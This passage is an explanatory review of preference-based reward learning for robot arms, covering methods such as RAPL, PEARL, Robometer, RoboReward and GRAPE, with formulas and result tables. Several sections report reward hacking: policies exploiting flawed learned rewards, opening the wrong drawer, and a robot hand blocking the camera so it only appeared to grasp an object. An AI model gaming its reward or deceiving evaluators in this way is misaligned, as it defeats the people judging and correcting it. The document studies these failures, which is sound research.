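Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated Jaco arm. The researchers trained a description on nine people's answers and used it to learn the tenth person's preferences. It worked almost as well as a description trained with the tenth person's answers included, and better than a random network. This is direct evidence that a description learned from one group of people can carry over to someone new, although the benefit was much smaller than in simulation. The researchers had told participants about the two relevant features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, so the study does not show that similarity questions can uncover features nobody has mentioned.

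The tests varied the preference and the person who held it, but not the kind of scene or object. The researchers removed the bystander for the user study, so the preference about people was tested only with answers from a program.

### Learning what matters in camera images

Both methods work from lists of positions, which a person or a program has to extract from the scene. RAPL, the method Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) present in *What Matters to You?*, learns its description of the scene from video instead. It starts with a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. The network turns each video frame into 32 numbers, and RAPL uses preference labels to adjust only the network's last layer.

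A judge ranks three videos of the task from best to worst. RAPL then adjusts the network until the second-best video lies closer to the best video than the worst one does. This again uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with distance in place of a score.

To measure the distance between two videos, RAPL uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to match one collection to another. Here the collections are the frames of the two videos, and matching two frames costs more the less alike their descriptions are. The same matching then provides the reward. If o_t is the robot's current frame and the frames o⁺ come from a video of preferred behaviour, then

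$$r(o_t) = -\sum_{t'} c\big(\phi(o_t), \phi(o^+_{t'})\big)\,\mu_{t,t'}$$

where φ is the learned description, c is the cost of matching two frames and μ records how much of each frame the method matches to each other frame. The labels only have to teach which details of an image count. Resemblance to a preferred video does the rest.

In the main simulated test, a Franka arm had to push two objects to a goal, and the preference was to push them together instead of one at a time. A program ranked 150 sets of videos. With these rankings, policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, while those trained on a standard reward model succeeded about 10% of the time at most. With only 25 rankings, RAPL reached about 45%. Tian and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if it completes the task with a high score on the true reward, so these figures reflect both whether the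 arm completed the task and whether it did so in the preferred way.

The RAPL study then used the reward learned from Franka videos to train a different arm, a Kuka, on the same task. It measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of the moments in a video matched the true reward's ranking, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement. RAPL's correlation fell from 0.59 on the Franka to 0.47 on the Kuka. The standard reward model scored 0.38 on the Franka, the arm it had learned from, and 0.31 on the Kuka. Kuka policies trained on RAPL's reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward, while the alternatives barely succeeded.

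The researchers also mapped which parts of an image most influenced each description. The standard reward model relied heavily on the robot arm and the background, while RAPL relied more on the objects and the goal. That fits the Kuka results, since the objects and the goal look the same whichever arm is pushing.

In a simpler simulation, a reward learned from videos of a short stick pushing objects also worked on a longer stick, and success rose from about 60% to about 80%. The gain comes from the longer stick itself, which is better at keeping objects together, but the result shows that the reward did not tie the robot to the short stick's way of moving.

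In all these simulations, the policy received exact positions, and only the reward depended on images. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a real Franka arm whose policy worked from camera images. They trained the policy on 100 demonstrations per task that showed various ways of doing it. The policy could usually complete the tasks, but it would grip a cup by the inside or squeeze a bag of chips in the middle. A person then ranked 20 sets of videos per task. The researchers used RAPL to learn a reward from these rankings, generated 200 more rankings with that reward, and tuned the policy directly on those. The table gives the share of attempts in which the person approved of how the robot did the task.

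| Preference | Before tuning | Standard reward model, 20 human rankings | RAPL, 20 human rankings | Direct tuning on 100 human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hold the fork by its handle and place it gently | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Hold the chip bag by its edge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Each score comes from 15 attempts, so a gap of 0.1 is one or two attempts. RAPL improves on the original policy by more than that in all three tasks. The saving in human effort also matters, because Tian and colleagues report that collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day.

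The real-robot test varied the starting positions of the arm and the object but did not include an unfamiliar cup or a new task. The evidence for transfer to another arm comes from simulation, where a program supplied the labels. RAPL also needs a video of preferred behaviour to compare against. A new task would probably need a new video even if the learned description still applied, because a video of an arm carrying a knife well does not show how to bag scissors.

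### Borrowing labels from another task

Researchers have so far tried to find a description that old and new cases share. In *PEARL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) measure the distances between trajectories within each of two tasks, then match the two sets so that trajectories far apart in one task correspond to trajectories far apart in the other. This works even when the two tasks use different numbers to describe their states.

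Let x_i be the labelled trajectories from the old task and y_j the unlabelled ones from the new task. PEARL looks for the matching T that minimises

$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|d_s(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\big|^2\, T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

where d_s and d_t are the distances within the old and new task, and T_ij is the weight on matching x_i with y_j. This is a form of optimal transport known as the Gromov–Wasserstein distance.

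Suppose the old task is carrying a knife and the new one is bagging scissors, with two trajectories in each. Trajectory x_1 passes wide of the shopper, x_2 passes close, and the shopper prefers x_1. Suppose also that the matching is already known:

| | y_1 | y_2 |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 (wide, preferred) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| x_2 (close) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The score for preferring y_1 is the weight matching y_1 with x_1 times the weight matching y_2 with x_2, or 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The opposite matching gives y_2 a score of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. PEARL rescales such scores to the range 0 to 1 and rounds them, so y_1 becomes the preferred trajectory here.

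The hard part is finding the matching. With two trajectories per task, each task has only one distance to compare. If that distance is 3 in both tasks, matching wide with wide and matching wide with close both preserve it perfectly, so we can't choose between them from the distances alone. A third trajectory can resolve this ambiguity. If the three distances are 1, 4 and 5 in both tasks, only one matching preserves them all.

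PEARL works with four trajectories from each task at a time, but the pairing that best fits the distances between trajectories may still not reflect what people care about. If the close passes resemble one another in the knife task but the wide passes resemble one another in the scissors task, PEARL could pair close passes with wide ones and transfer the preference in reverse.

### How well the borrowed labels worked

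Liu and colleagues tested PEARL on two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, Meta-World and Robomimic. For Meta-World, the labelled trajectories were two runs by a policy that could do the old task and two by a policy that moved at random. For Robomimic, they were the two best recordings from a set made by human operators and two random recordings. The preferences therefore favoured competent attempts over poorer ones, and the study reports no human labelling.

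About a quarter of the transferred labels were wrong. An ordinary reward model gives each moment in a trajectory a single score, and a wrong label can pull that score far in the wrong direction. PEARL's reward model gives each moment a mean score and a spread. Training draws five scores from this distribution and adjusts the model so that both the mean and the drawn scores fit the labels. A penalty keeps the spread from shrinking to zero, which would make the model an ordinary reward model again. When Liu and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of correct labels, PEARL's model performed better than an ordinary one, especially when more labels were flipped.

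The table compares policies trained on transferred labels with policies trained using an ordinary reward model and correct labels for the new task. It omits four pairs of tasks that started from closing a tap and gave similar results.

| Old task → new task | Transferred labels that were correct | Success with correct labels | Success with transferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button → open a window | 87% | 89% | 88% |
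| Press a button → close a door | 78% | 95% | 78% |
| Press a button → open a drawer | 77% | 97% | 84% |
| Press a button → sweep a ball into a hole | 70% | 86% | 80% |
| Put a nut on a rod → move a can | 70% | 36% | 35% |
| Put a nut on a rod → lift a cube | 63% | 69% | 74% |

Across all ten pairs, the average success rate was 78% with transferred labels and 84% with correct ones. The average with transferred labels was 71% without the allowance for uncertainty. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 30 points for the transfer from the button task to closing the door.

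These figures are weaker evidence that preferences transfer than they appear. In the cube task, more than a third of the labels were wrong, yet the policy did about as well as with correct ones, so the success rate there hardly depends on whether the preference carried over. PEARL also trains its policy on recorded attempts at the new task. For Meta-World, these came from an agent that had learned the new task from 2,000 to 8,000 labels of its own. PEARL did not use those labels, but it benefited from the attempts they made possible, and an engineer with a completely new task would not have such recordings.

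Labels were correct more often when the two tasks were more alike, and Liu and colleagues report that performance drops when the tasks differ substantially. Both tasks must also use the same robot actions, and the matching becomes slow with inputs as large as images.

### Starting from a reward model trained on many tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, accept that a new task needs some labels of its own and try to keep the number small. They train a reward model on labels from ten earlier tasks so that a little more training on a new task's labels will produce a good reward. The initial model does not need to suit any of the earlier tasks without further training.

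If ψ stands for the reward model's weights and D_i for the labels of task i, each round of this training makes the change

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\,\nabla_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha\,\nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

L is the usual loss for preference labels, and α and β are step sizes. The inner part takes one training step on a single task's labels, and the outer part measures how well the adjusted model fits that task. The method then changes the starting weights so that this step works better across all ten tasks. For example, opening a window or a drawer is a lot like opening a door, so a few labels may be enough to adapt the model from one of these tasks to another.

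On the new task, the robot asks about the pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagree most. After each batch of answers, training restarts from the pre-trained weights and uses all the answers so far. A version that kept training from its latest weights did worse.

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six Meta-World tasks held out of pre-training. It reached success rates near 100% on almost all of them with a twentieth of the labels that PEBBLE, an earlier method, used. PEBBLE had needed 25,000 labels to learn to open a drawer, and it did not learn a useful policy with the smaller number. A program provided the labels in this comparison. The researchers also trained policies from human labels and used the method on a real Franka arm.

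Only the new task needs fewer labels. Liu and colleagues put the number used in pre-training at 1.5 million. A program can produce that many when the earlier tasks have known rewards, but nobody has a ready-made reward for how considerately an arm moves around shoppers. The earlier tasks must also contain something relevant to the new preference. Opening doors and pushing blocks involve no bystanders, so practicing them is unlikely to help a robot learn to keep blades away from people.

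Unlike PEARL, this method continues to collect answers about the new task, which can correct a mistaken assumption from the old answers. However, the benchmark scores measure only whether the robot completed the task.

### Choosing questions for the place of use

An engineer who knows where the robot will work can ask better questions before it gets there. Engineers usually choose the questions that reveal the most about the reward's parameters. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out that some parameters may make no difference in the new setting, so asking about them doesn't help.

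Suppose a robot doesn't know whether a shopper wants it to keep a wide clearance or take the shortest path, or whether to move items over the conveyor belt or around it. All four combinations are equally likely. A question about either preference rules out two of them, so the usual approach rates both questions equally. But the next counter has no conveyor belt. If the robot asks about clearance, the two remaining possibilities agree on every path at the new counter. If it asks about the belt, two independent random draws from the remaining possibilities still have a 50% chance of disagreeing about clearance.

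Ellis and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing the next question Q:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w' \mid q}\, f(R_w, R_{w'})\Big]$$

Here q is a possible answer, R_w and R_w' are two rewards that would still be plausible after that answer, and f measures how well they agree. The designer can choose f to suit the setting where the reward will be used. For example, f can compare how the two rewards rank sample trajectories from the new robot.

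The researchers tested this in a simulation of an arm feeding a patient. They asked questions about a Sawyer arm to learn a reward for a Jaco arm. The unknown preference was where the spoon should end up, and the true reward increased as the spoon got closer to that point. A program answered the questions, and about 95% of its answers matched the true reward. Across 100 runs, rewards learned with the new rule agreed better with the true reward on the Jaco than those learned with the usual approach, on all three measures of agreement.

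The study compared rewards with other rewards and did not report how well the Jaco arm performed at feeding, so it provides no success rate or other direct evidence about the arm's behaviour. The method also needs sample trajectories from the new setting in advance, so it cannot be used in settings that were not anticipated, such as an unfamiliar counter.

The change of robot was also fairly mild for this preference, because the spoon's position means the same thing on both arms. But a reward based only on the spoon's position would give both arms' motions the same score even if the Jaco's elbow swung closer to the patient's face than the Sawyer's.

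## Why do learned rewards fail in new scenes, and does more data fix it?

A learned reward can fail even when the robot, the objects and the room stay the same. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes this failure as reward misidentification, where the reward model predicts unseen preferences well but a policy trained to maximise its scores behaves badly.

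They studied it on simulated robot arms. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. They made trajectories by adding different amounts of random movement to a skilled policy, and a program labelled every pair using the true reward. The largest set had 324 trajectories, which make 52,326 pairs. The test used 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

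| Task | Test preferences predicted correctly | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards were also higher for the poor policies than for the good ones. In Feeding, the poor policy received 277 points of learned reward and the good one received 124. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the policies were poor because that reward was wrong.

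Nearly all the feeding trajectories approached the mouth from the front. Along one axis, the spoon's position relative to the mouth was almost always negative and rose towards zero as the spoon came closer. The reward model learned that a higher value is better, rather than that a value closer to zero is better. These rules differ only once the spoon is past the mouth, and the policy moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. In Reacher, fast joint movement coincided with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the arm folded up and spun.

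The test pairs could not reveal these errors because they came from the same mix of trajectories as the training pairs and included few examples of a spoon behind a head. The policy caused the distribution shift by moving toward the states with the highest scores. A new room adds another source of shift.

### Two distances that always agree

Suppose that at the first counter the shopper always stands at the front edge. A path that passes 20 centimetres from the shopper is then also 20 centimetres from the edge. Let p be the distance from the person and e the distance from the front edge, both in metres, and let the reward be

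$$r = a\,p + b\,e$$

Since p and e are equal in training, the reward is (a + b)p, and the labels only determine the sum a + b. If the sum is 10, a path 60 centimetres from the shopper scores 6, a path 20 centimetres away scores 2, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 98% chance that people prefer the farther path. Any split of the 10 between a and b gives the same prediction.

In the new room, the shopper stands at the back of a table one metre deep. Path A passes 0.8 m from the shopper and 0.2 m from the front edge. Path B passes 0.3 m from the shopper and 0.7 m from the front edge.

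| Weights | Score of path A | Score of path B | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = 0 | 8 | 3 | A, well clear of the shopper |
| a = 5, b = 5 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| a = 0, b = 10 | 2 | 7 | B, close to the shopper |

If both weights start at zero, training ends in the middle row, because the two distances are identical and each label changes both weights by the same amount. The robot is then indifferent to how closely it passes the shopper, so a small difference in something else, such as path length, determines which path it takes.

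Another million comparisons from the first counter would still determine only the sum. A single comparison with the shopper at the back would help more, because if someone prefers A to B there, training raises a and lowers b. So the number of labels matters less than whether some come from scenes where the two distances differ.

### More labels, larger models and better questions

Adding labels helped in some of the tasks Tien and colleagues tested. In Feeding, the success rate rose from 6% with 780 labels to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In Scratching, it never rose above about 1%. They also tested a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, which the reward model could observe directly. For this robot, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one with 7,140 or more labels.

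A larger network did not reliably help. In one comparison, its reward was closer to the true reward than a small network's on the training data (a distance of 0.21 against 0.23, where zero means equivalent), but further away on the states that the policies later visited (0.71 against 0.60). Labelling errors in fewer than 3% of a simulated judge's labels also led to much poorer policies, while accuracy on the test pairs stayed high.

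Performance depended heavily on what the reward model could observe. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved results on Reacher but did not help on Feeding, where the model had misused an input that the true reward needs. Scratching improved only when the researchers added an input that directly recorded whether a scratch had occurred, much like the features that people taught the arm in Bobu and colleagues' experiments.

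Leaving out a relevant input did more damage. In another feeding test, policies succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included observations of the food and 4% when they did not. Without those observations, the arm brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Human judges can also lack relevant information. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which people watched a robot hand from one camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. More labels from that camera would have rewarded the same behavior.

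Tien and colleagues also tried collecting labels during training, which Christiano and colleagues had found important. In each of 50 rounds, Tien's team labelled comparisons involving ten new trajectories from the latest policy, but the policies still did badly. A penalty for straying from the training data made them worse, because they learned to exploit the penalty too.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied a harder version of the problem, where labels can only cover a fixed set of recordings. They built six small grid worlds with misleading cues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and goes still wherever it stops. Still water therefore predicts success in recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, even though the agent could stop anywhere.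 In another task, the agent must pick up a key that is usually yellow in training but can be any colour in the test.

The proposed remedy, IMPEC, selects informative questions and gets more labels from each answer. The reward model keeps a range of plausible weights, and the method picks the recording whose rank would narrow that range most. The judge then compares it with recordings that are already ranked to find its place among them. Placing a recording among 15 others takes at most four accurate answers, and its position implies a label against each of the 15.

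IMPEC earned a higher average return than standard preference learning on all six tasks, mostly because fewer of its runs settled on the misleading cue. On the task with lava to avoid, for example, the average rose from 8.7 to 17.7. But each task had only five runs, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Every method did poorly on a task where the agent had to find the right door. IMPEC may also be sensitive to wrong answers, since one misplaced recording produces many wrong labels.

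The method can only choose among existing recordings. If the shopper stands at the front edge in all of them, no ordering will separate the two distances.

### Training on a million trajectories

Another approach is to collect recordings from so many places that accidental cues no longer correlate with success. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a general reward model on RBM-1M, a collection of about 1.06 million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. About 450,000 of the trajectories come from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of recordings from many laboratories. The reward model is built on a vision-language model, a large network already trained on images and text, and evaluates a robot's video against a written instruction.

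The RBM-1M dataset deliberately includes failed attempts. Earlier general reward models learned mainly from progress labels, which are easy to make for a good demonstration because a program can assume that progress rises evenly from start to finish. That assumption is wrong when an arm drops a cup halfway through. The failed attempt is still clearly worse than a successful one, so Liang and colleagues use failed attempts in comparisons.

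The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{success}}$$

The progress target for frame t of a good demonstration with T frames is t/T, so the target for the fourth of eight frames is 0.5. For preference, the network takes two eight-frame videos together and predicts the probability that the first carries out the instruction better. If the first is better, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.11 for a prediction of 90% and 2.30 for 10%. The success part trains the network to recognise the frame at which the task is complete. In use, Robometer takes only one video, and its progress and success predictions serve as the reward.

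A program makes the comparison pairs in three ways. One way is to pair a better and a worse attempt at the same instruction, such as a demonstration and a failure. Another is to pair videos of different tasks and use the instruction for one of them. The other video then loses the comparison and gets a progress target of zero, however well the robot does its own task.

The remaining way is to rewind a video. The preferred video is a stretch of a good demonstration. The rejected video is the same stretch followed by part of it in reverse, with progress targets that fall during the reversed part. If the arm was lifting a cup, the rewound version shows it putting the cup back down. This gives the model examples of progress being undone without anyone recording them.

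### How well progress carried over to new scenes

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on several hundred trajectories they recorded in six new set-ups at three institutions. The six bodies in the test included human hands, and three of the six do not appear in RBM-1M. The closest competitors were models from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), trained to rate a finished attempt from 1 to 5.

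The main measure, Kendall's tau, compares pairs of attempts at the same task. It is the share of pairs the model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, which without ties means 82% right and 18% wrong. The better RoboReward model scored 0.50, or 75% right. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's much smaller data set, it scored 0.55, so the training method explains part of the gain and the larger data set explains the rest.

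Robometer was better at recognising a task than at judging how well the robot did it. It picked the right video in 98% of pairs that showed different tasks, but in only 83% of pairs that showed a better and a worse attempt at the same task.

The researchers also trained weaker versions and tested them on the same scenes:

| Version | Agreement with time in successful videos | Kendall's tau | Gap between successes and failures |
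|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preference labels, no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Full model, with failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Full data, without the pre-trained vision-language model | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first column of numbers hardly changes between the top three rows. It measures progress only through successful videos, so a model can score almost perfectly and still be poor at telling successes from failures. The comparisons improved that ability, and rewound video contributed most. Without it, Kendall's tau fell to 0.48, compared with 0.56 without pairs from different tasks and 0.59 without attempts of mixed quality. Tau reached only 0.33 when the network scored each video separately with the Bradley–Terry formula instead of seeing both together.

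Better rewards led to better policies. In one task, a Franka arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack on a cluttered table. The starting policy, a VLA called π0, succeeded in 20% of trials. After about 40 minutes of practice with Robometer's reward, it succeeded in 85%, compared with 55% after practice with RoboReward's. When the arm had to put corn in a pot and then add the lid, practice with Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while practice with RoboReward did not raise it. RoboReward often gave full reward for moving the wrong object. During practice with the bowl, it counted 45 failures as successes, while Robometer counted none.

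These tests have only 20 trials each, but they used real robots in scenes new to the reward model. They are good evidence that a model can learn to recognise progress in places it has not seen. Such a model is less reliable for detecting failures. In another test in unfamiliar scenes, Robometer flagged 77% of failures but also 30% of successful attempts.

### Variety counts for more than volume

The RoboReward study helps explain which data matter. Open X-Embodiment consists of successful demonstrations, so the researchers created failures and partial successes by changing the instruction paired with a video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction says to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it says to clean the pot. They also cut videos short to leave the task unfinished. A vision-language model checked the results and discarded doubtful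 ones. The researchers also added real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score policies on one kind of robot. The training set had 45,072 examples.

The accompanying benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, with task descriptions that do not occur in training. People checked every score. A model's error is the average distance between its rating and the correct one on the five-point scale. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error of 22 models, at 0.67, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. The ranking is dated, since the models are from 2025 or earlier, but the results show how much a model's error can vary with the recordings and the robot. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 on one group of recordings to 1.37 on another, and the larger RoboReward model's error on a two-armed robot was 1.39.

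Lee and colleagues then removed the artificial failures from their smaller model's training data. Its error on RoboArena recordings stayed at 0.80, because RoboArena supplies real failures from the robot used there. Over the whole benchmark, its error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, so the model had learned little about failures elsewhere from one kind of robot's failures.

The larger model also worked as a reward for training a real WidowX arm, on two tasks and in two settings that were new to it. Training raised the success rate from 5% to 50% for moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% for opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, the success rates reached 75% and 90%.

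In a simulated experiment, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that accuracy on held-out recordings is an effective guide to how well a policy will perform, whereas Tien and colleagues had found it a poor guide. The two findings are compatible if accuracy separates bad reward models from decent ones but doesn't reveal particular errors that a policy can exploit.

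### Policies that exploit the new models

In *CriticHack* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues found errors of this kind in both models. They trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. They determined what the robot had done from the simulator's records, which the reward models never saw.

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
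|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 23% | 26% |
| The simulator's record of task completion | 31% | 16% |

Success rose under every reward, but the policies trained on learned rewards also became much more likely to open the wrong drawer, a problem that the success rate alone would not reveal. On a real Franka arm, the Robometer policies had a wrong-drawer failure rate of 24%, compared with 8% for the starting policy and 10% for policies trained on true completion.

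Checking Robometer's overall accuracy would not have revealed this. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. But in most of those failures little happens, so they are easy to tell from successes. When the failure is a wrong-drawer attempt, Robometer scores the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer attempts make up only about 17% of the failures, so including them lowers the overall accuracy only from 91% to 85% (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85).

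Luo and colleagues explain the rise with the formula for the best policy that stays close to a reference policy, which multiplies the probability of each trajectory by e^(r/β). Under light training, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the outcomes it competes with. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. The remaining failures must then average about 0.18. With β at 0.5, and every attempt scoring the average for its type, the formula gives:

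| Outcome | Share before | Multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | e^1.28 = 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | e^1.22 = 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | e^0.36 = 1.43 | 47% |

Training increases both successes and attempts on the wrong drawer, and reduces attempts in which little happens, even though Robometer scores success slightly higher than the wrong drawer. The actual shares after training were 27% for success and 25% for the wrong drawer.

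The rule can be checked before training, using a few hundred labeled attempts by the starting policy. It was right in all nine cases that Luo and colleagues tried, and they had made seven of the predictions in advance. One task was to stack a red cube on a block while a similar cube stood nearby. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two starting positions, whichever cube was there. When the wrong cube stood in that position, training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements, wrong stacks disappeared. Robometer had been trained on a million trajectories, yet its scores still depended on position, a misleading cue much like the table edge in the earlier example.

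Robometer also kept giving higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer after the researchers changed the instruction to ask for the upper one. Its training pairs include videos of the wrong task, but a video of an entirely different task is much easier to reject than one of the right action on a neighbouring object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos of the right action on the wrong object.

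Another repair needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its original place and redraws the video. Robometer scores the redrawn video, so a robot that opened the wrong drawer gets no credit for it. Training with this reward gave the same results as training with true completion, with 31% success and 16% wrong drawers. The repair requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it does not apply directly to training on a real arm.

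An unmodified vision-language model can do even worse. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the model's predicted reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task.

### Why progress is not caution

All these results measure whether the robot did the task. Robometer's comparisons use no new human preference labels. The program ranks videos using existing records of success, progress and instructions, and it pairs two attempts at the same instruction only if one got further than the other. If an arm bags the scissors twice, once passing 20 centimetres from a shopper and once passing 60, both attempts are complete, so the program cannot rank one above the other.

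RoboReward has a similar gap because its scale rates only the final state. An arm that swings a blade past someone's face on the way can score as well as one that moves carefully. Robometer's new scenes do include a task that requires the robot to avoid one object while moving another, but it is one of more than 30.

A progress reward can even penalise caution. In the bowl experiment, the arm lost one point at each step until it succeeded, and Robometer's progress estimate, between 0 and 1, offset part of the loss. If an arm with this reward took ten extra steps to go around a shopper while its estimated progress was 0.5, it would lose about five more points. Training will favour the shorter path unless passing close to the shopper makes failure more likely.

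Robometer's preference loss could be trained on labels about how a robot performs a task, since it requires only a label for which of two videos is better. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has not learned to predict safety-critical states, and suggest adding an output trained on safety labels. Those labels would have to come from scenes varied enough that distance from a person is not consistently correlated with other features, such as distance from the edge of a counter.

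## Does tuning a robot policy on preferences help it with new objects?

GRAPE, which tunes a VLA directly on pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories, raised success rates on unfamiliar objects. However, a program generated its preferences, which mostly concerned whether the arm finished the task. Studies using human judgements have changed how robots do their tasks, but few have tested those changes on new objects.

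*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) started with OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters, and trained it by imitation. The policy then attempted each task five times. A program scored the attempts and paired the best with the worst, and further training made the best attempt more probable and the worst less probable.

### Comparing whole trajectories

The derivation follows the one by Rafailov and colleagues for language models, with a whole trajectory ζ in place of the response and the robot's instruction q in place of the prompt. The reference policy π_ref is the VLA after imitation learning. As before, the costly term Z cancels, provided that both trajectories have the same instruction and starting scene. For a preferred trajectory ζ_w and a rejected one ζ_l, the loss is

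$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\zeta_w|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_w|q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\zeta_l|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_l|q)}\right)$$

A VLA gives the probability of each action a_t after an observation o_t, not of a whole trajectory. Multiplying the action probabilities together gives the policy's share of the trajectory's probability. The rest depends on how the scene responds to each action, which is the same under both policies and drops out of the ratio. The logarithm then turns the product into a sum over the T steps:

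$$\log \frac{\pi(\zeta|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta|q)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(a_t|o_t,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|o_t,q)}$$

Small changes in action probabilities therefore add up over a trajectory. Suppose both trajectories have 50 steps, and tuning makes each action in the preferred one 1% more probable and each action in the rejected one 1% less probable. The two sums are about 0.5 and −0.5. With β at 1, the tuned policy implies a 73% chance that a judge would choose the preferred trajectory.

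The loss does not identify which action made a trajectory better or worse. If the arm in the rejected trajectory reaches neatly for a cup and then drops it, training makes the reach less probable as well as the drop, unless the preferred trajectory contains the same reach and the two effects cancel. Zhang and colleagues compared this loss with a step-wise version, which uses preferences about individual steps.

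### How a program ranks the attempts

GRAPE needs no human labels. A vision-language model splits each task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it to a bowl and dropping it. Other models locate the relevant points in the image, and the language model GPT-4o writes a short program that computes a cost for each stage.

For task completion, the cost is the gripper's distance from its current target. For safety, the cost in the moving stage is how far the gripper falls short of a 0.1 clearance from each obstacle, summed over the obstacles. Passing 0.04 from an obstacle adds 0.06 to the cost, and staying 0.12 away adds nothing. The program measures from a single point on the gripper, so the cost doesn't change if the arm's elbow hits something or a carried blade sticks out.

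The score for an attempt combines these costs C_1 to C_S with two other terms:

$$R(\zeta) = 0.01\,\log \pi(\zeta|q) + 0.01\,e^{-(C_1+\dots+C_S)} + 2\,I(\zeta)$$

The first term is higher for trajectories to which the policy assigns higher probability. In the last term, I is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Zhang and colleagues write that these weights let the three terms contribute comparably, but the terms do not appear comparable in the published formula. The generated costs are never negative, so the middle term, the cost term, lies between 0 and 0.01. Over 50 steps, a trajectory whose actions are each just over 2% more probable gains as much from the first term as the cost term can ever add. A path that hits several obstacles could therefore easily outrank one that hits none. Yet removing the cost term lowered average success in simulation from 43.1% to 36.8%, so the software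 may scale the terms differently. Readers cannot tell from the published formula how much weight the safety preference received.

The method needs little data. On a real Franka arm, five attempts at each of 15 tasks produced 75 trajectories, and pairing the best and worst trajectories for each task gave 15 pairs.

### Success on unseen objects

The simulated tests used SimplerEnv, a simulator designed to mirror tests on real robots. In the real tests, each policy attempted 30 tasks ten times each. The table gives success rates.

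| Test | Imitation | Step-wise tuning | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks | 28% | 32% | 43% |
| Simulation, unseen objects | 33% | 35% | 41% |
| Simulation, changed sizes and shapes | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Simulation, reworded instructions | 28% | 35% | 47% |
| Real arm, familiar tasks | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| Real arm, unseen objects | 25% | 38% | 53% |
| Real arm, new backgrounds and clutter | 35% | 43% | 55% |
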